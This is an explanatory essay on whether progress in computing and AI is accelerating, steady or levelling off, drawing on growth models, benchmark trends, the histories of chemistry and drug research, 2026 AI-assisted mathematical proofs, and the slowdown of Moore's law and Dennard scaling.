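# Is progress in computing accelerating, steady or levelling off, and what does each view imply for AI timelines?

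## What would acceleration, a steady state or a plateau look like?

Moore's law, a well-known measure of progress in computing, is the observation that chipmakers fit twice as many transistors onto a chip roughly every two years. Artificial intelligence (AI) relies on those chips, and several measures of AI progress have risen even faster. Researchers disagree about whether progress will accelerate, continue at a steady rate or level off.

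Acceleration would mean that advances come faster and faster. The mathematician I. J. Good argued for this view in 1965, writing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine. A steady state would mean that progress keeps a roughly constant pace for decades. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) takes a position close to this, pointing to thirty years of even improvement in computer chess. A plateau would mean that progress slows towards zero as it nears a limit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that AI progress may soon slow in this way, though it also calls continued exponential growth plausible.

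### Inputs, outputs and growth rates

A field's inputs are the researchers, money and compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system) that it uses. The field's outputs are what it produces, such as denser chips, new discoveries or more capable programs. One field's output can be another's input, as when AI companies use the cheaper chips that the chip industry produces.

For AI, output usually means the abilities of frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given date. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that "frontier model" has no agreed definition, and that some governments use a threshold of training compute instead. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rejects fixed thresholds and defines the frontier by capability, so the boundary moves as the technology does. Because a graph of the frontier shows the best capability reached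 so far, it can level off but cannot fall.

Fast growth in inputs does not guarantee fast growth in outputs. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index of model ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has risen linearly by 14 points a year. Similarly, according to Princeton CITP, the ratings of chess programs climbed almost linearly for more than thirty years while computing power and algorithm performance both grew exponentially. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), exponential growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) may bring linear growth in ability, exponential growth or anything in between.

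It also matters whether a claim is about a level or a growth rate, because sales can reach a record while their growth slows. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's count. If sales start at 1, sixfold growth takes them to 6, a gain of 5, and 2.5-fold growth then takes them to 15, a gain of 9. The growth rate drops by more than half, but the yearly gain nearly doubles.

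### Four paths

The table follows four quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after a year, give or take a rounding error.

| Path | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 56.4 | 72.1 |
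| Faster than exponential | 1 | 2 | no finite value | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The linear path adds the same amount every year, so its growth rate falls, from 100% in the first year to 50% in the second and 33% in the third. The exponential path has a constant growth rate and so a constant doubling time, here one year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that each doubling brings as much growth as all previous history combined. The S-curve starts out like the exponential, is roughly straight in the middle and flattens as it nears its ceiling.

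The last row needs more explanation. Its first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on without end. Those times add up to only 24 months:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 24

Infinitely many doublings fit into two years, so the quantity passes every finite level before they end. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a mechanism in 1985. If AI did the research that makes computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would also double the researchers' speed and halve the wait for the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, all the rest would be complete by the end of year four.

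Solomonoff's example comes from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, who also shows how one equation generates most of these paths:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is the level, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. Growth is linear when r = 0, because there is no feedback, and exponential when r = 1. When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning A reaches infinity at a finite date. The last row of the table shows the case r = 2, where the level after t months is 24/(24 − t).

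Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Users of the hyperbolic model expect it to fit for a while and then fail, probably as growth nears some limit. The acceleration view requires shrinking doubling times but not a mathematical singularity, because growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. For example, if the doubling times were 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by one, two, three and so on), each doubling would be quicker than the last, but the total time would still grow without bound.

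A single increase in pace is also different from continuing acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves on four measures of ability and found a speed-up on three of them. Two straight lines fit those three best, a slower one for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That pattern would mean the pace increased once. But several curves that steepen continuously fit nearly as well, so the pace could still be rising.

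### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

In year 3 of the table, the exponential, which has no ceiling, is at 8. The S-curve, which levels off at 100, is at 7.5, and an S-curve that levels off at 1,000 would be at 7.9. Someone whose measurements are off by 10% could not tell which of the three curves they were seeing.

The equation for the S-curve shows why. It is the exponential equation with a brake:

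dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The brake reduces growth by the fraction A/K, where A is the current level and K is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, it removes 1% of the growth at the start, about 8% in year 3 and half when the level reaches 50. Early data therefore contain almost no information about K. By the time the brake is easy to see, the curve is near its inflection point, where the yearly gains begin to shrink. On this type of curve, the inflection point is at half the ceiling, so only one doubling remains.

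METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's results and put the inflection point in June 2025, which had already passed when they wrote. They conceded that data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the next model released exceeded their curve. That is strong evidence against the ceiling they fitted, but an S-curve with a higher ceiling would also fit the new result.

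A forecaster needs to know something about the mechanism behind a trend to predict its ceiling. In an epidemic, the ceiling is the number of people the disease can still infect. For aircraft, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of a given type of engine. The airspeed record also shows how a series of S-curves can form one long climb. Each type of engine improved, reached its limits and was replaced by a better one, until the record stopped at about 3,500 km/h and nobody had enough reason to pay for the next step. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for technologies that multiply one another's effects. Total progress stays roughly exponential, at a weakening rate, until the last technology in the series passes its inflection point. Evidence that one method of building AI has reached its limits is therefore weak evidence that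 AI as a whole has, unless there is also reason to think that no successor is coming.

### "Steady" on which scale?

The same history can be a straight line on one scale and an exponential on another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI. They took the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and fitted a single capability number to each model. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, in a straight line. They then set these numbers beside METR's time horizons and found a close fit (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect) to the formula

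time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

An extra 0.55 units of capability multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so a constant gain of 0.55 units a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months. The current index gives a similar result. Epoch AI says that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is one doubling every 4.3 months.

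Neither scale is the true one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extrapolates a doubling time of seven months, the figure METR first reported for time horizons, and concludes that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. If task length is what doubles, the 5,000-fold increase is in task length, and treating it as an increase in capability requires a further assumption. ECI scores can't support such multiples because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes GPT-5 look 15% better. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the two models score 1.81 and 2.65, which makes GPT-5 look 46% better.

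Chess ratings have the same ambiguity, which weakens the case that Princeton CITP built on them. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8. If a program gains the same number of points each year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, so it is misleading to call its progress "merely linear" even though its rating rises linearly.

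Changes of trend on a stated scale are more informative. Epoch AI calls the absolute slope of its index, the ECI, meaningless, but treats a change in the slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. Acceleration would mean gaining more ECI points each year than the year before, or more doublings of the time horizon each year. These comparisons assume that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability. Ho and colleagues assume that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shape as capability rises, and the distances between models would be somewhat different under another assumption.

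### Two meanings of "steady state"

The physicist John Ziman used "steady-state science" to mean science whose inputs (size and funding) have stopped growing. In growth economics, a steady state means that output grows at a constant rate. A field can be in a steady state in one sense but not the other.

A model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 makes the conflict plain. In the form that Ord gives, it reads

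dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β, above 0, accounts for new ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. If both exponents are set to 1 for simplicity, the equation becomes dA/dt = δL. A fixed number of researchers then adds a fixed amount to the technology each year, so its growth rate falls, as in the linear path in the table. The number of researchers would have to double every year for the technology to keep doubling every year.

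In this model, a computing field that was steady in Ziman's sense would slow down in the economists' sense. A constant growth rate, such as that of Moore's law, can depend on continually growing effort and could fall once that effort levelled off.

### What an AI timeline is

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a specified level of ability. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), but people who discuss AGI often do not seem to agree on what it is, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues observe in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses narrower milestones, described in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Its "Automated Coder" is an AI that fully automates software engineering, and its "top-expert-dominating AI" outperforms the best human experts at virtually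 all cognitive tasks. Two forecasters who agree completely about the pace of progress may still give dates five years apart because they have different milestones in mind.

The choice between the three views also matters more when the milestone is further off. The exponential reaches a milestone at level 8 in the table in 3 years, the S-curve about a month later, and the faster-than-exponential path in 21 months. For a milestone at level 64, the exponential needs 6 years, the S-curve about seven and a half, and the linear path 63, while the faster-than-exponential path arrives before the end of year 2. An S-curve with a ceiling of 50 never reaches level 64.

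## How do mature sciences such as chemistry and biology advance?

Chemistry, biology and mathematics have far longer histories than AI. Those histories include long periods of steady advance and give an idea of how much more effort a science can need to keep up the same pace.

### Exponential growth and its limits

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted journals, papers and scientists back to the seventeenth century. Most of his counts had grown exponentially since then, doubling every 10 to 15 years. The number of scientific journals rose from about 100 in the early nineteenth century to 1,000 by the middle of the century and 10,000 by 1900, a tenfold rise every 50 years, or one doubling every 15.

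Price used this growth to explain why 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive in his day. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years, it doubles three times during a 45-year career, so about seven in every eight scientists in history are still working. The share would have been much the same in 1800.

He was sure such growth had to end, because the number of scientists was rising much faster than the population. Another hundredfold increase, he joked, would mean two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He expected science to follow an S-curve and thought it had already reached the middle. But he also saw that one S-curve can follow another. The number of known chemical elements rose quickly in the early 1800s, when Humphry Davy used electric currents to split compounds, then levelled off as chemists ran out of elements that were easy to find. It rose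 again when physicists supplied new techniques.

The number of papers has not levelled off in the sixty years since Price wrote. Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz (2021), in *Growth Rates of Modern Science*, estimated long-run growth at 4.1% a year, a doubling every 17 years, and found that the number was still rising in the twenty-first century. Price had good reason to believe in a ceiling, but he could not tell how far away it was. Growth has continued partly because countries with few scientists in 1963, above all China, later trained millions.

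In *Prometheus Bound* (1994), the physicist John Ziman argued that governments in rich countries would no longer give research an ever larger share of national income. He called this level funding a "steady state", and described it as "dynamic" because the research itself keeps changing. In his account, a growing system can open a new field without closing an old one, but under a level budget each new laboratory takes its money from an existing one. Funders therefore rank projects, concentrate equipment in fewer places and demand evidence of results, while young scientists spend longer on short contracts. Ziman also noted that experiments become more sophisticated and expensive, so a level budget pays for fewer of them each year.

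Ziman's book is about institutions and does not measure how fast knowledge grows. World research spending has kept rising since 1994, so science as a whole has not yet entered the steady state he describes. The records of chemistry and drug research come almost entirely from periods when inputs were growing.

### Chemistry: a steady rate for two centuries

*Exploration of the Chemical Space and Its Three Historical Regimes* (Eugenio Llanos, Wilmer Leal and colleagues, 2019) used Reaxys, a database of the chemical literature, to find when each of more than 14 million compounds was first reported. The annual number of new compounds grew by 4.4% a year from 1800 to 2015. At that rate, it doubles every 16 years and grows about 10,000-fold over the whole period. Output fell sharply in both world wars and then returned to the trend. New theories did not change the long-run rate either.

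The study divides this history into three periods, mainly by how much output varied from year to year. Until about 1860, growth averaged 4.0% a year but was erratic. Chemists then developed structural theory, which describes how the atoms in a molecule connect, and could plan new molecules. From 1861 to 1980, output was more regular and grew by 4.6% a year. Since 1981, when compounds that bond carbon to metals became more prominent, output has been more regular still but has grown by only 3.0% a year, a rate that doubles it in nearly 24 years. Thirty-five years of data are not enough to tell whether chemistry has begun to slow permanently.

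The growth comes from a routine method. According to *Spaces of mathematical chemistry*, which reviews this work, chemists usually combine no more than three starting materials, and very often one of them is a substance whose chemistry they know well. Chemists repeatedly use a few of these "toolkit compounds", such as acetic anhydride and methyl iodide. Each new compound can go into further reactions with the same toolkit, so the number of possible experiments grows with the number of known substances.

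The number of new compounds chemists reported each year grew at a nearly constant rate for two centuries, which makes it the best example in any science of what economists call a steady state. Sustaining that rate probably took constantly growing effort. If the number of chemists doubled every 10 to 15 years, as Price found for scientists in general, the average chemist reported no more new compounds in 2015 than in 1815, and perhaps fewer.

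A count of compounds is also a poor measure of understanding. Chemists formulated the periodic system of the elements in the 1860s, but *The expansion of chemical space in 1826 and in the 1840s* (Leal, Llanos and colleagues, 2022) found that its main structure was already recognisable in the compounds known some 25 years earlier. Since the 1860s, the yearly output of new compounds has doubled about nine times, a rise of more than 500-fold. Yet *Challenges for the periodic systems of elements* (2019) reports that the 1860s system still held up well when tested on a sample of 4,700 two-element compounds. Chemistry has advanced greatly since then, including through the quantum theory that explains the table, but nobody would say that its rate of advance has risen 500-fold.

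### Drug research: more money for each success

The trend in drug research runs opposite to Moore's law. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) compared new drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration with the industry's inflation-adjusted spending on research and development (R&D). From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars spent halved about every nine years. They called this "Eroom's law", which is "Moore" spelled backwards. The fall over those sixty years was roughly a hundredfold, the figure Scannell gives in a later essay for the OECD.

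By 2010 a new drug cost an average of $2.17 billion in R&D, including failures, according to the Soft Machines blog post *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*. If the trend continued, a single drug would cost more than the world's economic output in 2329, an extrapolation described in the post as ludicrous.

In *Lessons from 60 Years of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2009), Bernard Munos found that drug companies had produced new drugs at a nearly constant rate since 1950. Their spending grew exponentially over the same period.

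Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes for the decline in the efficiency of drug research, including what they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if the Beatles' records were free and every new song had to be better. Drug companies face a similar problem because old drugs become cheap when their patents expire, and a new drug for the same disease has to improve on them. Over time, research shifts to diseases that nobody has managed to treat. Another cause is that regulators tighten the rules after each safety scandal and rarely loosen them. Companies also spent heavily on extra staff and projects in the hope of beating their rivals to market.

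The fourth cause, and the most relevant to computing, is that the industry came to rely on basic research and brute force. Companies identified a protein that seemed to matter in a disease and then tested huge numbers of molecules against it. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of molecules that one chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times. If the number of molecules had been the bottleneck, new drugs should have become much cheaper.

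Scannell and Jim Bosley (2016) offered an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. A company cannot test a million molecules on patients, so it tests them on a substitute, such as cells or mice. If the substitute is a poor predictor of what happens in people, a bigger search mostly finds molecules that do well on the substitute but not in patients. In their calculations, raising the correlation between the test and the real outcome by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

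Eroom's law is an imperfect guide to progress in drug development. It gives a minor variation on an old drug the same weight as the first treatment for a fatal disease. Some of the extra spending also paid for better evidence of safety and effectiveness, which patients value. In *Breaking Eroom's Law*, Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) found that the number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then rose modestly. They linked the change to better information about the causes of disease, more work on rare diseases and regulators' greater willingness to approve drugs for conditions with no good treatment.

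### Does discovery slow as a field grows?

Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) looked for a slowdown across science as a whole in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, which studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field grew, its most-cited papers received a larger share of the citations. In electrical and electronic engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it.

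Chu and Evans think the cause is a shortage of attention. Nobody can read 100,000 papers a year, so researchers rely on well-known ones, and a new idea has to compete with too many others to gain a following. If they are right, adding researchers to a large field could delay the replacement of old ideas. But their evidence is a correlation, and a field may keep citing the same papers because those papers are correct.

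Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) used a more direct measure in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*. They reasoned that a disruptive paper makes earlier work less relevant, so later authors cite it without citing the papers that it built on. Their index is equivalent to

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six of ten later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Scores can range from −1 to 1. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by between 92% and 100%, depending on the field, from 1945 to 2010. For patents, it fell by 79% in computers and communications and by 92% in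 drugs and medicine from 1980 to 2010.

Much of that fall may come from faulty data. In *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) pointed out that when a database has no reference list for a paper, it cannot count later citations to those references. B and R are then both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it has any citations at all. Such records are more common for older papers, so the average score would have fallen as record-keeping improved, even if science had not changed. Holst and colleagues argued that the decline largely disappears without these records. In *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation*, Alexander Petersen and colleagues (2024) raised the separate problem that reference lists have become longer, which makes a later paper more likely to share at least one reference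 with the paper being scored.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when they leave out papers without references, even in the dataset their critics preferred. The decline may therefore be real, but it would be unwise to rely on the figure of 92% to 100%. Their original paper also found, though this gets less attention, that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed about the same. A constant number of breakthroughs among a growing number of papers would lower the average. It would also mean that science advanced at a steady pace while its inputs grew exponentially.

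In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI forecasts, note that the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed on every measure they could find. They call this contrast the "production-progress paradox". The AI researcher François Chollet likewise holds that science advances linearly despite exponential growth in resources, and the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in several industries.

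Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the bottleneck is scientists' ability to absorb and act on new ideas. If so, a tool that helps them write more papers would not speed up progress, just as adding a lane to a road does not shorten the queue at a toll booth. It could even slow progress by giving scientists more to read. Their case depends partly on the studies by Chu and Evans and by Park and colleagues, so it shares the weaknesses of citation data. Scientific progress has no agreed unit, and a measure that misses recent breakthroughs would make progress appear to slow even if it had not.

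### Can a mature science speed up again?

Some mature fields have sped up sharply, usually after a new technique arrived. DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in a genome, has the clearest record. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of reading a human-sized genome at the sequencing centres it funds. The table gives rounded costs and the halving times they imply.

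| Period | Cost at the start | Cost at the end | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | $95 million | $7 million | about 19 months |
| 2007–2011 | $7 million | $8,000 | about 5 months |
| 2011–2022 | $8,000 | $500 | about 33 months |

Until 2007, the sequencing centres used improved versions of a method from the 1970s, and sequencing costs fell about as fast as Moore's law would predict. They then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. The new technique followed its own S-curve, with costs falling almost a thousandfold in four years and then more slowly than before the switch. Extending the 2007 to 2011 trend would have led to a forecast of less than a cent per genome by 2022.

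Cheap sequencing also had little immediate effect on the supply of medicines. Scannell points out that sequencing improved more than computer chips did during the same decades in which the number of drugs per dollar fell a hundredfold. Making one step thousands of times cheaper does not speed up the whole process if another step limits the pace.

Protein structure prediction is a similar case in which the new technique was AI. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1994, researchers have held a contest called CASP every two years to predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best scores barely improved in the decade before 2018. In 2020, a program called AlphaFold 2 from the company DeepMind reached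 a median score of 92.4 out of 100 across all the proteins. A score of about 90 is close to what experiments achieve. By 2022, DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had determined fewer than 200,000 structures in the previous fifty years.

The thousandfold difference overstates the gain in knowledge. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some of its most confident predictions were wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses that speed up experiments without replacing them. AlphaFold 2 also depended on earlier, slow work, because DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had found. Knowing a protein's shape helps only with an early stage of drug research, and a company still has to find a molecule that works and test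 it on people.

Mathematics has no experiments to wait for, and AI produced its most surprising results there in autumn 2026. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven "Millennium Prize Problems". In the next 26 years mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Then, within eleven weeks, researchers at two AI companies announced solutions to two more.

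The first announcement came on 8 September, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof concludes that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether this was possible. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (word fragments). Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step.

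Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though the article's verdict still depended on further scrutiny. About two days after the announcement, International Business Times reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it.

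The second result has much stronger verification. It concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function whose zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Riemann proposed that all the zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, as Hindustan Times notes in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but checking examples could never prove it because there are infinitely many zeros. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis "the most classical and compelling" of the seven problems.

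On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct. These are the volunteers and specialists who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics. They endorsed the proof on four grounds:

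- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib before Alpöge's work.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the one in Mathlib. A computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so this step matters.
- Several separate programs, some by outside contributors and in different programming languages, checked the proof itself.

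Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also published his checks of the proof. He confirmed that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms and covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Datta (2026) writes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that another team has reportedly compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and found it correct.

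Acceptance takes longer than verification. The Clay Institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had not decided whether to award the prize and that its rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

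Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also released a 79-page paper on 20 November with their own Navier–Stokes result. It claims that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force acting on it. This claim has much weaker support. A few days later, nobody outside the team had reported checking it, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

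Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann proof and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he had not mastered, and he admits in his note that his summary of those parts might make no sense. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but noted that no human yet fully understood it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation to help his colleagues.

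Mathematicians are divided over this gap between proof and understanding. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compared the result to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, sees it as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Both can be right, depending on what progress means. Mathematics sped up abruptly in autumn 2026 if progress means knowing which statements are true. If it means understanding why they are true, the pace depends on how quickly people can study the proofs, or on whether AI can also explain them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's toll booth would be a real obstacle, at least for human mathematicians.

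The proofs are strong evidence against a plateau in mathematics. They are weaker evidence of continuing acceleration, because two famous problems are too few to establish a trend and sequencing costs show that a faster pace can be short-lived.

### Which of these conditions apply to computing?

Computing has some of the features that slow older sciences. Newcomers have more to learn each decade. Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man*, found that American inventors were getting older at first patent, specialising more and working in larger teams. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects and found that large teams tended to extend existing ideas, while small teams introduced more new ones. They used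 the same disruption index that Holst and colleagues criticised, but they also compared teams within the same period, which makes changes in record-keeping over time less of a problem. Chu and Evans's figures for electrical engineering are also relevant, because that field is closely related to computer science.

Most software research does not have to wait for slow physical experiments, as drug research does. Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen (2016) estimated that a successful drug takes about eight years to get from its first test in people to approval, and that only about one in eight drugs tested in people succeeds. Faster thinking would not shorten those years much, because diseases take time to progress and side effects take time to appear. A programmer can often test a change within minutes. Training a large AI model can take months and cost a great deal, but it is still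 much faster than a series of clinical trials.

Software companies also have less trouble with the Beatles problem. A drug that works slightly better than a cheap old one may not earn back its development cost, but a slightly better program can replace its predecessor through an update. Most software updates don't need a regulator's approval.

Like drug research, computing often relies on tests that are poor substitutes for the result researchers want. AI developers can try thousands of variations against a benchmark, just as drug companies can screen millions of molecules against a protein. This works well in mathematics because the proof checker Lean tests exactly what the researcher wants, a valid proof. Few other tasks have a test as good. If a benchmark is a poor predictor of how useful a model will be, a faster search will raise scores without helping users much.

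The slow steps return when people use AI for chemistry or medicine. Eroom's law is therefore a poor guide to how fast software can improve, but a better one to how soon improved software will lead to new drugs. Chips are physical products made in increasingly expensive factories, so they have more in common with drugs than software does.

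## Have computer hardware and classical algorithms already slowed?

Progress in some parts of computer hardware has slowed sharply. From 1986 to 2003, the speed of a single processor took less than two years to double. At the rate of the late 2010s, doubling would take twenty years. But since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year, close to the rate at which ordinary processors improved in the 1990s.

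### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip would double every year. He changed this to every two years in 1975, and the prediction is known as Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and today's chips have billions. Intel began to fall behind Moore's forecast around 2000, and by 2018 its chips had about one-fifteenth as many transistors as he had forecast, a shortfall of nearly four doublings. The computer scientist John Hennessy (2020) noted in a talk that the fall in the cost of each transistor was slowing even faster than the growth in their number.

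The rise in transistors' speed depended on a separate rule, Dennard scaling, which the engineer Robert Dennard worked out in the early 1970s. It holds that as transistors shrink, the power used by each square millimetre of chip stays the same. The power that a transistor uses is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency, or how many times a second the chip's clock ticks. Suppose engineers make every part 30% smaller, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage each fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 of its former power, or about half. The new chip has twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and gives off no more heat.

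This stopped working when the voltage could not fall any further. A transistor switches on at a certain voltage, and if designers set that threshold too low, current leaks through even when the transistor is off. By then, as Mark Horowitz (2014) explains, processors had also reached about 100 watts, the most that a cheap and reasonably quiet fan can cool in an office. With V fixed, the same 30% shrink leaves each transistor using about as much power as before (0.7 × 1 × 1.4), so a chip with twice as many gives off twice the heat. Keeping the clock at its old speed limits the increase to 40%. Chip designers therefore stopped raising clock speeds and began to switch off idle parts of the chip.

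### The slowdown in single processors

*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), a chapter of Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook, tracks forty years of processor speeds on a standard set of programs. The doubling times below follow from its growth rates.

| Period | Growth in speed per year | Doubling time | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | Better transistors |
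| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Better transistors and new processor designs |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | End of Dennard scaling |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | Limits on dividing work between processors |
| 2015–2018 | 3.5% | 20 years | End of Moore's law, in the authors' view |

Clock rates account for much of the change. They rose by almost 40% a year between 1986 and 2003 and by less than 2% a year afterwards. Neil Thompson (2020), who studies the economics of computing at MIT, compared a 25 MHz chip from 1985 with a 3 GHz chip from 2002. If clock rates had kept rising at that pace, chips would have run at about 270 GHz in 2018, rather than about 4 GHz.

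From this table alone, computing appears to have accelerated in 1986 and approached a plateau thirty years later. But the table stops at about 2018, so it does not measure today's processors, and its last row covers only three years.

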